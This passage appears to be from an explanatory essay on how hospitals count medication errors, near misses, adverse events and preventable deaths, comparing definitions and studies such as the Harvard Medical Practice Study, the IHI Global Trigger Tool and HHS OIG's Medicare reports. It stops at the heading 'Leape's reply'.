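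The best-known figures on interception come from Bates, Cullen and colleagues (1995), in *Incidence of Adverse Drug Events and Potential Adverse Drug Events*. They followed all 4,031 adult admissions to 11 wards in two Boston hospitals over six months. Nurse investigators read every chart daily, and the researchers prompted nurses and pharmacists to report incidents. Two reviewers independently classified each incident. Staff intercepted 48% of the errors made when a drug was ordered and none of those made when a nurse gave it.

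The difference reflects the hospitals' defences and is not evidence that nurses were more careless than doctors. A wrong order goes through whoever copies it, the pharmacist who dispenses the drug and the nurse who gives it, and any of them may notice the error. When a nurse picks up the wrong syringe at the bedside, the patient is usually the only other person who could catch the mistake.

A count of injuries therefore understates how often things go wrong at the early stages. Bates and colleagues traced 56% of preventable drug injuries to ordering and 34% to administration, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1. But if staff catch 48% of dangerous orders and no administration errors, the 56 ordering errors in every 100 injuries are what remains of about 108 (56 ÷ 0.52), while the number of administration errors stays at 34. If uncaught errors are equally likely to cause injury at either stage, there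 were about three dangerous ordering errors for every dangerous administration error.

The count of zero interceptions at the administration stage is probably a little too low. In *Fix and forget or fix and report*, a nurse describes someone on a busy shift grabbing the wrong bag of intravenous fluid, realising it and putting it back. That is an interception, but it leaves nothing in the chart, so researchers would hear of it only if the nurse told them. Even so, the bedside was clearly the weaker point. According to PSNet's summary, the work by Bates and colleagues provided the rationale for computerised ordering and for bedside barcodes, which give nurses a check they didn't have before.

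### The case for counting near misses

The argument for counting near misses is that they are far more common than injuries and have the same causes, and that people report them more willingly because nobody was hurt. A hospital could then learn how to prevent injuries without waiting for them to happen. Barach and Small, in *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps*, make this case from a review of reporting systems in aviation, nuclear power and other industries. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* describes the greater frequency and the shared causes as founding premises of incident reporting in hospitals.

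Larger counts would make real changes easier to detect. Chance alone makes a count of rare, independent events vary by roughly its square root. A hospital with 4 serious injuries a year can expect swings of about 2, so it can't tell from that count whether a new safety measure has prevented an injury. If it also has 400 near misses a year, chance swings are about 20, and a fall of 100 would stand out.

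It is uncertain how much more common near misses are than adverse events. Barach and Small say they are 3 to 300 times as common, and the Institute of Medicine says 7 to 100 times. These ranges are too wide to be much use for calculation, and they partly reflect different definitions. Bates and colleagues, who counted only errors with the potential to injure, found somewhat fewer potential adverse drug events than actual ones. Near misses are also a minority of the reports that hospitals collect. Mueller, in *What is Near-Miss Reporting?*, writes that only 15% of more than 5 million reports to one US safety organisation were labelled "near miss".

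That low share suggests that the absence of injury isn't enough to make people report. The nurse who described the wrong bag of fluid had been told to report such things, but said that "we would drown in paperwork". Another interviewee in the same study said that nurses didn't consider an order written in the wrong chart a near miss if they could get a doctor to correct it. Some nurses may also be unsure what the term means. Mathoto, Mothiba and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 nurses in South Africa for *Exploring the knowledge gaps and reporting procedures for adverse events*, and some confused near misses with adverse events.

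Aviation is the usual example of successful incident reporting. The main US system for reporting flight incidents collected more than 500,000 reports over about 25 years. It offers pilots confidentiality and limited immunity from penalties, and Barach and Small note that reports fell noticeably when trust in such systems weakened. So pilots were willing to report at least partly because of these protections.

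Barach and Small also argue that hindsight distorts the analysis of near misses less than the analysis of injuries. This is plausible, since anaesthetists judged care much more harshly when the injury was permanent. But the same bias could make reviewers too lenient about near misses, if they excuse careless work because it did no harm.

### Heinrich's ratio

The belief that minor and major accidents share their causes owes much to Herbert Heinrich, an American pioneer of industrial safety. In 1931 he estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. Safety managers often draw this as a triangle, with the major injury at the top. Many concluded that reducing the accidents at the bottom would reduce serious injuries in proportion.

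Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, tried to find the data behind the ratio and failed. A later co-author of Heinrich's book told Manuele that he had relied entirely on the earlier editions, which describe the evidence inconsistently. The first mentions only a "most interesting and absorbing study", and the fourth, 28 years later, says the study covered more than 5,000 cases. The description of the accidents also changed, while the numbers stayed the same. In the first edition all 330 had the same cause, in the second they were "similar", and by the third they were of the same kind and involved the same person.

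Manuele thinks no such database existed. If 300 in every 330 accidents caused no injury, more than 4,500 of the 5,000 cases must have been harmless, and few firms in the 1920s would have kept files on those. The ratio also gives absurd results for some kinds of accident, since it implies that a builder who falls through a hole on the tenth floor has a 10 in 11 chance of escaping unhurt.

Many people who quote the ratio also misread it. Heinrich's "major injury" was any case that went to an insurer or the state compensation commissioner, which in practice meant almost anything beyond first aid. Manuele describes a safety director who thought that one death and 30 lost-time injuries in a year confirmed the ratio, although all 31 were major injuries by Heinrich's definition.

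### Do minor and major accidents have the same causes?

Heinrich could have been right about the causes of injuries even if his numbers were wrong. Manuele's main statistical evidence against him is that from 1999 to 2003 American workers' compensation claims worth less than $2,000 fell about five times as much, in percentage terms, as those above $50,000. This undermines the idea that all injuries fall in proportion. It is weaker evidence against his view of the causes, since employers may have worked harder on the hazards behind small claims, or workers may have stopped claiming for slight injuries.

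Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, tested whether less serious events predict deaths at the same workplace, using records from 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012. Each additional event without an injury was associated with 8% higher odds of a death at that mine in the following year. Much of this was because bigger mines have more events of every kind. After the researchers adjusted for hours worked and other injuries, the increase was 2% per event, or about 22% for ten events. Each permanently disabling injury was associated with 37% higher odds, but injuries that only led to missed days of work no longer predicted deaths.

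So minor events did help predict later deaths, but only slightly. They were also more serious than "minor" suggests. Mines must report roof falls, explosions and failures of hoisting equipment even if nobody is hurt, and these have little in common with a typing slip in a drug order. The result also doesn't show that particular accidents share causes, because a badly run mine could have more roof falls and more vehicle deaths for different immediate reasons.

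The shape of the triangle depended on how Yorio and Moore sorted the injuries. In their first analysis, the least serious injuries predicted deaths slightly better than those that caused missed days of work. When they grouped mines by total days lost instead, the risk of a death rose steadily with severity. However, they chose the boundaries between the groups after looking for points where the risk changed, so the steady rise is weaker evidence than it seems.

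Studies that directly compared the causes of near misses and damaging accidents have had mixed results. The Institute of Medicine cites railway research that found broadly similar patterns of causes, while Yorio and Moore cite a study that found distinct causes. In health care the evidence is thin. World Health Organization guidelines, quoted in *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)*, say that people assume the underlying failures are the same, though this is "not proven".

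Near misses can mislead even if they have the same causes as harmful errors. According to the Institute of Medicine, Bates and colleagues found that modest drug overdoses were more likely to cause harm than massive ones, because staff were more likely to carry out the orders. Both kinds of error came from a lack of knowledge about the drug. An experienced pharmacist will notice that an order for 200 mg looks wrong but may miss an order for 35 mg. A file of intercepted errors will therefore contain too many obvious errors and too few of the plausible ones that get through.

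Yorio and Moore report that Taxis and colleagues looked for a fixed ratio of harmless incidents to serious harm in health care and found no evidence of one. In industry, a study published by the American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP) confirmed that slight injuries outnumber serious ones but found that the ratio differed from company to company. *Can the Heinrich ratio be used to predict harm from medication errors?* points out that a fixed ratio would let researchers estimate changes in serious harm from the much more frequent harmless incidents.

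When the ratio of errors to serious injuries isn't fixed, total errors can fall without any drop in serious injuries. For example, a hypothetical ward has 900 mix-ups a year between similar painkillers, which cause nausea at worst, and 100 tenfold overdoses, which cause all its serious injuries. Halving the mix-ups would cut total errors by 45%, from 1,000 to 550, but wouldn't reduce serious injuries. Managers would do better to track each kind of error separately and give priority to those that could cause serious harm.

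### What might have happened

An error counts as a near miss only if somebody judges that it could have caused harm. Barach and Small cite a definition of an incident as an event that could have been an accident "under slightly different circumstances", but reviewers can reasonably disagree about how different the circumstances may be. In PSNet's example of the wrong pills, an alert patient refused them, but a confused patient might have taken them. If reviewers may imagine a frailer or more confused patient, they can classify almost any drug error as a near miss.

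Some classifications don't require this judgement. *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care* points out that the World Health Organization's scheme groups incidents that carried no risk of harm with those in which a timely intervention prevented harm. A misfiled letter about parking and a tenfold overdose caught in time could both count as "no harm".

A change in the number of reported near misses is just as hard to interpret. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 near misses in one year and staff report 5% of them, making 50 reports. The next year there are 800, but after a campaign staff report 15%, making 120. The published count has more than doubled even though the hospital has become safer. Wald and Shojania warn that more reports may reflect a change in an organisation's culture rather than a decline in safety. They also cite a study in which junior doctors reported more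 events when someone prompted them every day, but quickly stopped once the prompts ended.

Even a perfect count of near misses could rise because the hospital got better at catching errors. If it hires another pharmacist who catches overdoses that would once have reached patients, some injuries become near misses, although the doctors make as many errors as before. To distinguish better catching from worse prescribing, the hospital has to count both the errors it caught and those that got through, and search for both in the same way each year.

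## Adverse events: harm caused by care, with or without an error

Adverse events include injuries caused by uncaught errors and injuries from care in which nobody made an error. Leape, Brennan and Laird (1991) identified errors in 58% of the adverse events in the Harvard Medical Practice Study and none in the other 42%.

Reviewers who count injuries don't have to judge whether anybody did something wrong. They still have to decide how serious an injury must be, how far care must have contributed to it, whether failing to treat someone counts as harming them, when the harm must have happened, and whether several linked injuries are one event. Researchers who answered these questions differently have published rates from 2.9% to about a third of hospital admissions.

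### Two definitions

Brennan, Leape and colleagues (1991), in *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*, classed an injury as an adverse event if medical care, not the patient's illness, had caused it, and if it lengthened the hospital stay or left the patient with a disability at discharge. They counted death as a disability. Their Harvard study was meant to inform a debate about malpractice lawsuits, and they took their concepts from the law of injury claims. They reviewed 30,121 records from 51 hospitals in New York State and estimated that 3.7% of admissions in 1984 involved an adverse event, or nearly 99,000 events among 2.7 million patients. They attributed about 28% of these to negligence, meaning care below the standard expected of physicians in the community.

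The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American non-profit, wanted a measure that hospitals could use to track their own safety over time. In *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events*, Griffin and Resar (2009) define an adverse event as an unintended physical injury that medical care caused or contributed to, and that requires additional monitoring, treatment or hospital care, or ends in death. They tell reviewers to ask whether they would be happy if the event had happened to them. The definition excludes psychological harm. It also excludes surgical scars, because they are an intended result of the operation.

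The table applies both definitions to the same cases.

| Case | Harvard study | Global Trigger Tool |
|---|---|---|
| A patient has a stroke during a necessary and properly performed angiogram. | Yes | Yes |
| Doctors diagnose sepsis but never give antibiotics, and the patient dies. | Yes | No, because it is an omission |
| The correct dose of gentamicin damages the child's kidneys, and she stays an extra week. | Yes | Yes |
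| The 200 mg overdose impairs her kidneys. Doctors treat her, and she recovers and goes home on the planned day. | No, because she has no disability or longer stay | Yes |
| An antibiotic gives a patient a rash. A nurse gives him an antihistamine, and he goes home well and on time. | No, for the same reason | Yes |
| The 200 mg overdose does the child no harm. | No | No |

A rate of adverse events is a poor guide to how well people did their work. The stroke counts under both definitions even though the doctors did nothing wrong, while the death from sepsis, the clearest case of bad care in the table, counts under only one. In New York, the rate ranged from 0.6% of admissions for newborn babies to 16.1% for vascular surgery, but the share of adverse events due to negligence did not differ significantly between specialties. Brennan and colleagues attributed the high rates to riskier cases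 rather than less competent specialists. This is plausible, but their reviewers agreed much less about negligence (kappa 0.24) than about adverse events (0.61), which makes real differences in negligence harder to detect.

In their SESAME checklist from September 2026, Griffey and colleagues ask researchers to disclose the choices that affect the count, but do not recommend either definition. Researchers should define the outcome and say whether an injury counts only if somebody had to intervene. They should also give their standard for causation, the time frame, and their rules for omissions and for injuries that lead to further injuries. Such details are often missing. Griffey and colleagues cite a systematic review in which 23% of studies using the Global Trigger Tool did not specify how many people carried out the first stage of their review.

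### How serious the injury must be

The Harvard threshold leaves out minor injuries, which are common. Of the adverse events that met it, 57% still caused only a minor impairment that cleared up within a month, and 14% led to death.

When a definition requires harm to lengthen a patient's stay, the count depends on how long patients would have stayed anyway. A two-day drug reaction will probably delay discharge for a patient who was due to go home the next day, but it may not for one who was due to stay another week.

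The Global Trigger Tool has a lower threshold. It uses categories E to I of the medication error index but drops their references to error, so the mildest injury that counts is temporary harm that required an intervention. This threshold is not entirely consistent with the Institute's definition, which also mentions additional monitoring. Griffey and colleagues read the tool as excluding a mild allergic reaction or a slightly low oxygen level that staff only monitor.

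Griffin and Resar count an abnormal test result as an adverse event only if the patient is harmed. A very low blood sugar counts if the patient becomes dizzy and needs glucose, but not if the patient feels nothing. Vomiting once or twice is not usually harm, but prolonged vomiting that interferes with eating or recovery is. They leave the cases in between to each hospital's review team. They estimate that a reviewer working alone catches about 75% of adverse events, and find that a second reviewer helps most with the milder categories, E and F. A lower threshold for harm therefore adds many injuries that reviewers easily miss or dispute. Because reviewers' skill varies from place to place, Griffin and Resar advise hospitals to compare their rates only with their own earlier ones.

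### How far care was the cause, and how sure reviewers must be

Researchers can require that care *caused* the injury or only that it *contributed*. Suppose the child arrives dehydrated and with a severe infection, both of which strain the kidneys, and then receives gentamicin. A reviewer might readily accept that the drug contributed to her kidney failure but hesitate to say the drug caused it. Griffey and colleagues warn that this choice can significantly change estimates of harm.

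Reviewers can also interpret "caused" broadly. Brennan and colleagues describe a comatose patient with advanced lung cancer who was on a ventilator. Inserting a catheter into a large vein let air into the patient's chest, which may have been the immediate cause of death. The reviewers attributed the death to the medical injury, even though the patient might have lived only a few more hours or days without it.

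Reviewers then rate their confidence on the six-point scale, which comes from the Harvard study:

| Score | Evidence that care caused the injury |
|---|---|
| 1 | Virtually none |
| 2 | Slight to modest |
| 3 | Less than 50–50, but a close call |
| 4 | More than 50–50, but a close call |
| 5 | Moderate to strong |
| 6 | Virtually certain |

Brennan and colleagues averaged the scores of two physicians and required an average of at least 4. The scale measures how confident a reviewer is that care contributed to the harm, not how much it contributed. A reviewer can be virtually certain that gentamicin slightly damaged kidneys that were already failing, or think it only just more likely than not that the drug did all the damage.

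Even if every reviewer judges the odds correctly, a cut-off can give a misleading total. Suppose 100 children have kidney failure, and for each there is a 40% chance that the drug, not the infection, caused it. The drug injured about 40 of them, but each case scores a 3, so the count is zero. If the chance is 60%, all 100 cases count, although the drug injured only about 60 children. Griffey and colleagues advise researchers not to reduce such scales to a yes or no without a good reason.

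Brennan and colleagues tested the reliability of these judgements by having a second team review 318 records from two hospitals. One review found 48 adverse events and the other found 56, but they agreed on only 35 of the 69 records in which either found one. This suggests that a statewide rate can be fairly stable across reviewers even when the verdict on a particular patient is not. The stability doesn't show that the rate is right, because both teams had the same training and could have shared the same biases.

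### Harm from doing nothing

The Harvard study counted injuries from omissions, but the Global Trigger Tool excludes them as far as possible. In Griffin and Resar's examples, a patient who bleeds into her brain after doctors give her a blood thinner has had an adverse event. A patient who has a stroke after doctors fail to treat his high blood pressure has received poor care, but his stroke doesn't count as an adverse event.

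Griffey and colleagues give two reasons for leaving omissions out of the count of adverse events. What doctors ought to do changes as medicine advances, so the count could rise each year even if care stayed the same. Judgments about omissions are also particularly prone to hindsight bias. Researchers who include omissions reply that hospitals can learn a lot from them.

Excluding omissions makes sense for following one hospital over time, but it can reward inaction. A ward that prescribes fewer drugs will record fewer drug reactions, while patients harmed by not getting a drug they needed may never appear in the count.

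The rule is also hard to apply consistently. Griffin and Resar count pressure sores that develop in hospital, and most blood clots that do, without asking whether staff neglected to prevent them. Yet these injuries often result from omissions. *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022), a study by the US Department of Health and Human Services Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), describes an immobile patient whom staff did not turn regularly and who developed two pressure sores. The trigger tool's rules would include those sores but exclude a death from untreated sepsis.

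### When the harm happened

Patients can suffer an injury during one hospital stay and discover it during another. Brennan and colleagues therefore recorded when each injury occurred and when it was discovered, and counted only those discovered during the stay they had sampled.

| When care caused the injury | When it came to light | Adverse events | Counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the sampled stay | During the sampled stay | 647 | Yes |
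| During the sampled stay | During later outpatient care | 78 | No |
| During the sampled stay | During a later hospital stay | 67 | No |
| During earlier outpatient care | During the sampled stay | 167 | Yes |
| During an earlier hospital stay | During the sampled stay | 319 | Yes |

The reviewers identified 1,278 adverse events and counted 1,133 of them. The rule prevents an injury that spans two stays from being counted twice. Under it, injuries from earlier care also substitute for those that patients discovered only after leaving, many of which the reviewers could not find.

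As a result, 486 of the 1,133 counted events, or 43%, came from care before the sampled stay. The 3.7% is a reasonable estimate of the share of hospital patients in New York who were found to have been harmed by medical care, but not of the share whom a hospital injured during a given stay.

The Global Trigger Tool also counts injuries from before admission, because it measures what the patient experienced. This can confuse a hospital tracking its own performance. At Missouri Baptist Medical Center in St Louis, the rate fell from over 90 adverse events per 1,000 patient-days in 2004 to 20.5 in 2007, then rose to 31 in 2008. Staff traced the increase to events that happened before patients were admitted.

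Griffin and Resar say that injuries present on arrival make up less than 10% of the total, but the share was 38% (1,301 of 3,430 injuries) in a study by Kennerly and colleagues that HHS OIG cites. The study covered 9,017 patient records from eight hospitals, and including injuries present on arrival raised the share of admissions with harm from 21% to 33%. Griffey and colleagues ask researchers to state their time frame, and the examples they reprint include limits of 30 days and of three months before admission.

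### When one injury leads to another

HHS OIG describes an 89-year-old patient who needed surgery to remove dead tissue from the small intestine. The doctors delayed the operation for five days without good reason. The intestine deteriorated and pus spread through the abdomen, and the patient went into septic shock, suffered a kidney injury, became delirious and died. The physicians who reviewed the record counted the sequence as one adverse event, although counting each injury separately could have produced five or more.

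Griffin and Resar count one event if a single drug causes both vomiting and a harmful shortage of platelets. They also count one event if either of two drugs could have caused a patient's vomiting, because there is no way to tell which one did.

Some chains of adverse events are harder to recognise. In one study that Griffey and colleagues quote, researchers excluded injuries that arose from the care of an earlier adverse event. If a patient returned to hospital with an infected artificial joint, then fell on the ward and broke a bone, they counted the infection but not the fracture. The infection is causally linked to the fracture because it brought the patient to the ward, but it may not have made a fall more likely than for any other patient there. A hospital trying to prevent falls would need to know about the fracture.

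### Australia and the United States in 1992

Two studies of patients admitted in 1992 show how much these choices matter. *Incidence and Types of Adverse Events and Negligent Care* (Thomas, Studdert and colleagues, 2000) applied methods similar to Harvard's to 15,000 records from Utah and Colorado and found adverse events in 2.9% of admissions. The Quality in Australian Health Care Study, with apparently similar methods and a similar sample size, reported 16.6%.

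A rate almost six times as high could mean that Australian hospitals were far more dangerous. To find out, investigators from both studies, including Thomas, compared their methods and found five important differences:

- Australian nurses passed on every record that documented a link to an earlier admission. American nurses applied time limits that depended on the patient's age.
- The Australians accepted weaker evidence that care was the cause.
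- Two physicians reviewed each case in Australia, but only one did in the United States.
- The Australians counted all adverse events associated with the sampled admission. The Americans counted only those that belonged in an annual rate.
- The Australians included some types of event that the Americans left out.

When the investigators analysed the Australian data using the American methods, the rates became 10.6% for Australia and 3.2% for Utah and Colorado. The Australian rate was still more than three times the American one, but the gap had shrunk from 13.7 percentage points to 7.4, so differences in method explained a little under half of the original gap.

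Runciman, Webb and colleagues (2000), in *A Comparison of Iatrogenic Injury Studies in Australia and the USA II*, investigated the remaining difference between the two countries' rates. They sorted every adverse event into one of 98 categories and compared the rates in each. The rates did not differ significantly in 38 categories, which held 67% of the American events and 28% of the Australian ones. In another 33 categories, which held 31% of the American events and 69% of the Australian ones, Australia had seven times as many events. The remaining 27 categories held about 2% of the American events and 3% of the Australian ones.

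Applying those shares to the adjusted rates gives about 7.3 events per 100 admissions in Australia and 1.0 in the United States for the 33 categories with the large difference. They account for roughly 85% of the remaining gap. The difference was therefore concentrated in certain kinds of event, and it was also concentrated in the less serious ones:

| Share of admissions with an adverse event leading to | Australia | Utah and Colorado |
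|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Major disability | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Minor disability | 8.4% | 1.3% |

If Australian care had been three times as dangerous, we would also expect more deaths and major disabilities in Australia. Runciman and colleagues suggest instead that the American reviewers were less inclined to report certain problems as adverse events, and that the two countries had different thresholds for admitting and discharging patients. They found no definite difference in the quality of care.

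Their explanation fits the figures but remains a hypothesis, because the reviewers in each study judged only their own country's records. Settling it would require both groups to judge the same records. The similar death rates don't rule out a moderate difference in safety either, since 0.3% of 15,000 admissions is only about 45 deaths. The comparison does show that studies using the same written method can still differ threefold, mostly in minor injuries, where reviewers have the most discretion.

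### A quarter of Medicare patients

HHS OIG used the Global Trigger Tool's low threshold and included omissions, as the Harvard study did. It examined the records of 770 randomly chosen Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. Medicare is the US public insurance for people who are over 65 or disabled. Nurses screened 834 admissions for warning signs, and physicians reviewed 393 of them in full.

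They found 299 injuries and estimated that 25% of Medicare patients, or about 258,000 people in a single month, had suffered at least one. HHS OIG uses "adverse event" only for the more serious injuries, in categories F to I, and calls those in category E "temporary harm events". By that definition, 12% of patients had an adverse event, including those who also had temporary harm, and another 13% had only temporary harm.

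In a typical case of temporary harm, a diabetic patient's blood sugar fell to 50 mg/dl after a high dose of insulin. The patient became dizzy, and staff gave them orange juice and glucose tablets. Without treatment, such an episode can lead to coma and death. In the most severe cases, adverse events contributed to the deaths of 11 patients in the sample. Several of these patients were already terminally ill or had a poor prognosis, so the injury may only have hastened their deaths.

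Omitting the mildest category would cut the number of injuries from 299 to 115, but even the 12% is about twice the Harvard study's 5.9% rate for patients aged 65 and over. Worse care is one possible reason, but HHS OIG also counted a transfer to a higher level of care as serious harm, even if it didn't lengthen the stay, and Medicare includes younger people with disabilities. HHS OIG's earlier study had put the harm rate at 27% in October 2008, but the 2018 sample was too small to show whether the two-point fall was real.

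The physicians judged 43% of the 299 injuries preventable, but HHS OIG counted all of them. Two Medicare payment policies cover far fewer. One reduces payments to the hospitals that do worst on a list of hospital-acquired conditions, and only 5% of the injuries were on that list. The other gives hospitals no extra money for treating certain conditions that they should have prevented, and its list covered 2% of the injuries.

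Narrow criteria explain part of this. The list for reducing payments includes surgical wound infections only after colon operations and abdominal hysterectomies, so an infection after back surgery didn't qualify. Hospitals also omitted billing codes. Five injuries in the sample were on the list of conditions that earn no extra payment, but the hospitals had entered the relevant code for only one. A search of the bills for those codes, used to measure harm, would have found one injury out of 299.

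### Harm that hospitals did not record

HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether they had known about these injuries. Its July 2025 report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, traces the injuries through the hospitals' incident reports and other surveillance systems. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals answered questions in 2023 about 266 of the 299 injuries. They had not captured 49% of these, and HHS OIG could not tell whether they had captured another 16%. The headline's "more than half" is therefore right only if the hospitals also missed some of the unclear cases.

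The hospitals had definitely captured 94 injuries, or 35%, which is better than the 14% that HHS OIG found in a similar exercise in 2012. But they were no more likely to have captured serious injuries than temporary ones, so the missing half included serious injuries too.

The most common reason, given for 46% of the missed injuries, was that staff did not consider what had happened to be harm. For another 18%, it was not the hospital's usual practice to record such events. HHS OIG blames narrow definitions of harm. It counts all harm "regardless of preventability, severity or cause" (report quoted in BenefitsPRO, 2025). A hospital that defines harm as the result of a mistake would leave out the stroke during the angiogram and the kidney damage from the correct dose.

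Hospitals gave similar reasons for not investigating injuries they had captured. They said that the injuries were not preventable, that they already knew the cause and had dealt with it, or that the injuries were known complications or side effects of treatment. Of the 48 captured injuries for which HHS OIG had enough information, hospitals investigated 17 and made improvements after 11.

If staff don't record injuries they judge unpreventable, nobody can later check whether they were right, or notice that a supposedly unavoidable complication is twice as common in their hospital as elsewhere. Staff can still reasonably spend less time investigating these injuries. HHS OIG recommended that the two federal agencies responsible for Medicare and for research on health care quality align their definitions of harm and develop a common classification. Both agreed, but HHS OIG still lists the recommendation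 as unimplemented.

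## Preventability: judging whether better care would have avoided the harm

A *preventable adverse event* is harm that better care would have avoided. Nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared under better care, so reviewers have to imagine it, as did the physicians who called 43% of the Medicare injuries preventable. Reviewers first have to decide how good the imagined care should be.

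### Better than what?

Suppose the child gets the correct dose of gentamicin on a Friday, and the drug builds up in her blood over the weekend. A blood test on Saturday would have shown this in time. But the hospital doesn't measure gentamicin levels at weekends, and neither do most hospitals of its size. By Monday the drug has damaged her kidneys.

| Standard of comparison | Was the damage preventable? |
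|---|---|
| Ideal care, with every useful test available | Yes |
| Accepted practice, meaning what competent doctors do in similar hospitals | No |
| What this hospital could have done that day | No |

If most similar hospitals ran the test at weekends, the second answer would change to yes and the third would stay the same. The third standard is fair to the staff on duty, but it excuses the hospital for anything it never set up. Managers deciding whether to open the laboratory on Saturdays need the first standard, because they need to know how much harm the test would prevent.

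Studies of preventable deaths have used different standards of care. An American questionnaire, quoted in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016), asked how likely the patient was to have survived "if care had been optimal". In Canada, *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017) used care that a group of peers would accept as standard. The instructions to its reviewers, which appear in Kobewka's *Preventable Deaths at Acute Care Hospitals* (2016), describe high-quality care as the best you can expect in the average Canadian hospital. Optimal care would presumably save more patients than this, so the American question should produce a higher figure for preventable deaths even if reviewers judged the same cases.

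Reviewers judging preventability also have to specify whose care should have been better. One of the Canadian patients lived in a nursing home and came to hospital because opioids had slowed her breathing. The hospital sent her back, the home gave her opioids again, and within 24 hours she was back in hospital with the same problem, where she died. A message telling the home to stop the drugs might have saved her, and the four reviewers rated her death 50, 50, 100 and 100 on a scale where 100 means completely preventable. But at least half of them judged that the necessary action was needed before her final admission. A count of deaths preventable by better care during the final admission would exclude hers.

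### Preventable, negligent and ameliorable harm

Harm can be preventable without being negligent, because a competent doctor can make a slip and still meet the standard expected of doctors in the community. The Harvard reviewers found errors in 58% of adverse events but negligence in about 28%. If all the negligent cases involved errors, about 30% of adverse events resulted from an error that wasn't negligent.

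Kobewka notes that many researchers call an adverse event preventable if an error caused it. Comparing the care given with ideal care can lead to a different judgment. In the weekend case, no staff member made an error, yet a Saturday blood test would have protected the child.

PSNet also distinguishes *ameliorable* harm, which nobody could have prevented but which could have been milder. Suppose the correct dose starts to damage the child's kidneys before any test could show it. The laboratory reports the damage on Monday, but nobody reads the result until Wednesday, and two more days of the drug make the damage worse. Reading the result on Monday would have reduced the injury but not prevented it. If reviewers can answer only "preventable" or "not preventable", they will probably choose "not preventable", and the count will omit the unread result.

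Studies of deaths are particularly likely to miss ameliorable harm, because they focus on whether the patient would have survived with better care. Rodney Hayward, an American physician, led one of the best-known studies. In an interview for Patient Safety Alert's *New report confirms quality problems are extensive*, he said that for very sick patients, errors that cause pain or unwanted treatment can matter more than errors that shorten life.

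### When an unavoidable infection becomes avoidable

The standard also changes as medicine improves. Bacteria can enter the blood through a central line, a tube that doctors insert into a large vein to give drugs and fluids. Many doctors once considered some of these infections unavoidable in intensive care. Peter Pronovost and colleagues (2006) introduced five simple practices in 103 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan. Staff washed their hands, covered the patient fully during insertion, cleaned the skin with chlorhexidine, avoided the groin and removed lines that patients no longer needed. The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of line use to 1.4 within 18 months.

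The study had no control group, so other improvements may have contributed to the fall in infections. If the five practices caused the whole fall, they prevented about four in five infections. A reviewer can't use this figure to judge whether a particular infection was preventable, because a patient whose nurses and doctors followed all five practices can still get one.

A hospital might have 10 such infections in 1995 and another 10 in 2010. Reviewers who apply the knowledge of the time might call 2 of them preventable in 1995 and 8 in 2010. The count of preventable infections would quadruple even though the total number of infections stayed the same. It is useful to know that the hospital failed to adopt a better method, but the trend would make its care look four times as dangerous as before.

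This is why Griffin and Resar tell users of the Global Trigger Tool not to rate preventability. They argue that an event nobody can prevent today may become preventable with the next innovation, and that a measure whose definition kept changing could not track harm over time. Their rule makes sense for that purpose. Researchers could also keep the trend comparable by applying one year's standard to every record, but they would still rely on reviewers' judgements about what care at that standard would have achieved.

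### Scales and the 50% line

Reviewers usually record these judgements on a graded scale, such as the six-point scale they also use for causation. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues compared British and American reviewers, who chose from five answers: definitely preventable, probably preventable, uncertain, probably not preventable and definitely not preventable. The reviewers also estimated the chance of prevention as a percentage.

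The usual cut-off is "more likely than not", or a chance above 50%. It comes from injury lawsuits, where courts use it to decide whether a defendant is liable. The reviewers applied it fairly consistently, switching from "uncertain" to "probably preventable" when their estimate passed about 50%. In three British reviews, however, reviewers called a death definitely preventable but put the chance at 0%, 4% or 5%, apparently because they had misread the scale.

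A cut-off is better suited to deciding a court case than to counting preventable deaths, because it can distort the total, as the cut-off for causation can. In *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015) recommend averaging the percentages instead and multiplying by the number of deaths. This gives the right total if the percentages are accurate, which is hard to achieve.

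Reviewers agree less about preventability than about harm. The Dutch committee that judged 50 records twice was reasonably consistent about whether an adverse event had occurred, but Klein and colleagues found its judgements of preventability only fairly reliable.

### The 111 deaths of Hayward and Hofer

In *Estimating hospital deaths due to medical errors*, Hayward and Timothy Hofer (2001) examined how much such disagreement affects the results. They sampled 179 of the 4,198 deaths in 1995 and 1996 at seven hospitals for American military veterans. They excluded 66 patients who had advanced cancer or were receiving only comfort care, and two whose records wrongly showed that they had died during that stay. Fourteen specialists in internal medicine wrote 383 reviews of the remaining 111 deaths.

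The sample deliberately included many patients with abnormal blood chemistry or toxic levels of a heart drug, because these often indicate problems with care. Hayward and Hofer therefore weighted the results to represent the hospitals' deaths more fairly. Their estimates depended heavily on what they counted:

| What they estimated | Share of deaths |
|---|---|
| At least possibly preventable | 22.7% |
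| Probably or definitely preventable | 6.0% |
| Preventable after adjusting for disagreement and extreme ratings | 1.3% |
| As above, and the patient would have lived three months in good cognitive health | 0.5% |

The 22.7% figure apparently includes deaths that reviewers marked "uncertain". Before weighting, reviewers gave that answer in 17% of reviews and chose "probably" or "definitely" preventable in under 9%.

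The figure fell from 6.0% to 1.3% because of the way reviewers disagreed. According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, when one reviewer blamed a death on an error, most of the others who had read the same record nearly always disagreed. Hayward and Hofer treated these isolated high ratings largely as noise. Hayward told Patient Safety Alert that the typical case was a difficult decision about a very sick patient, not an outright blunder, and that many supposed errors were differences of opinion.

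### Leape's reply

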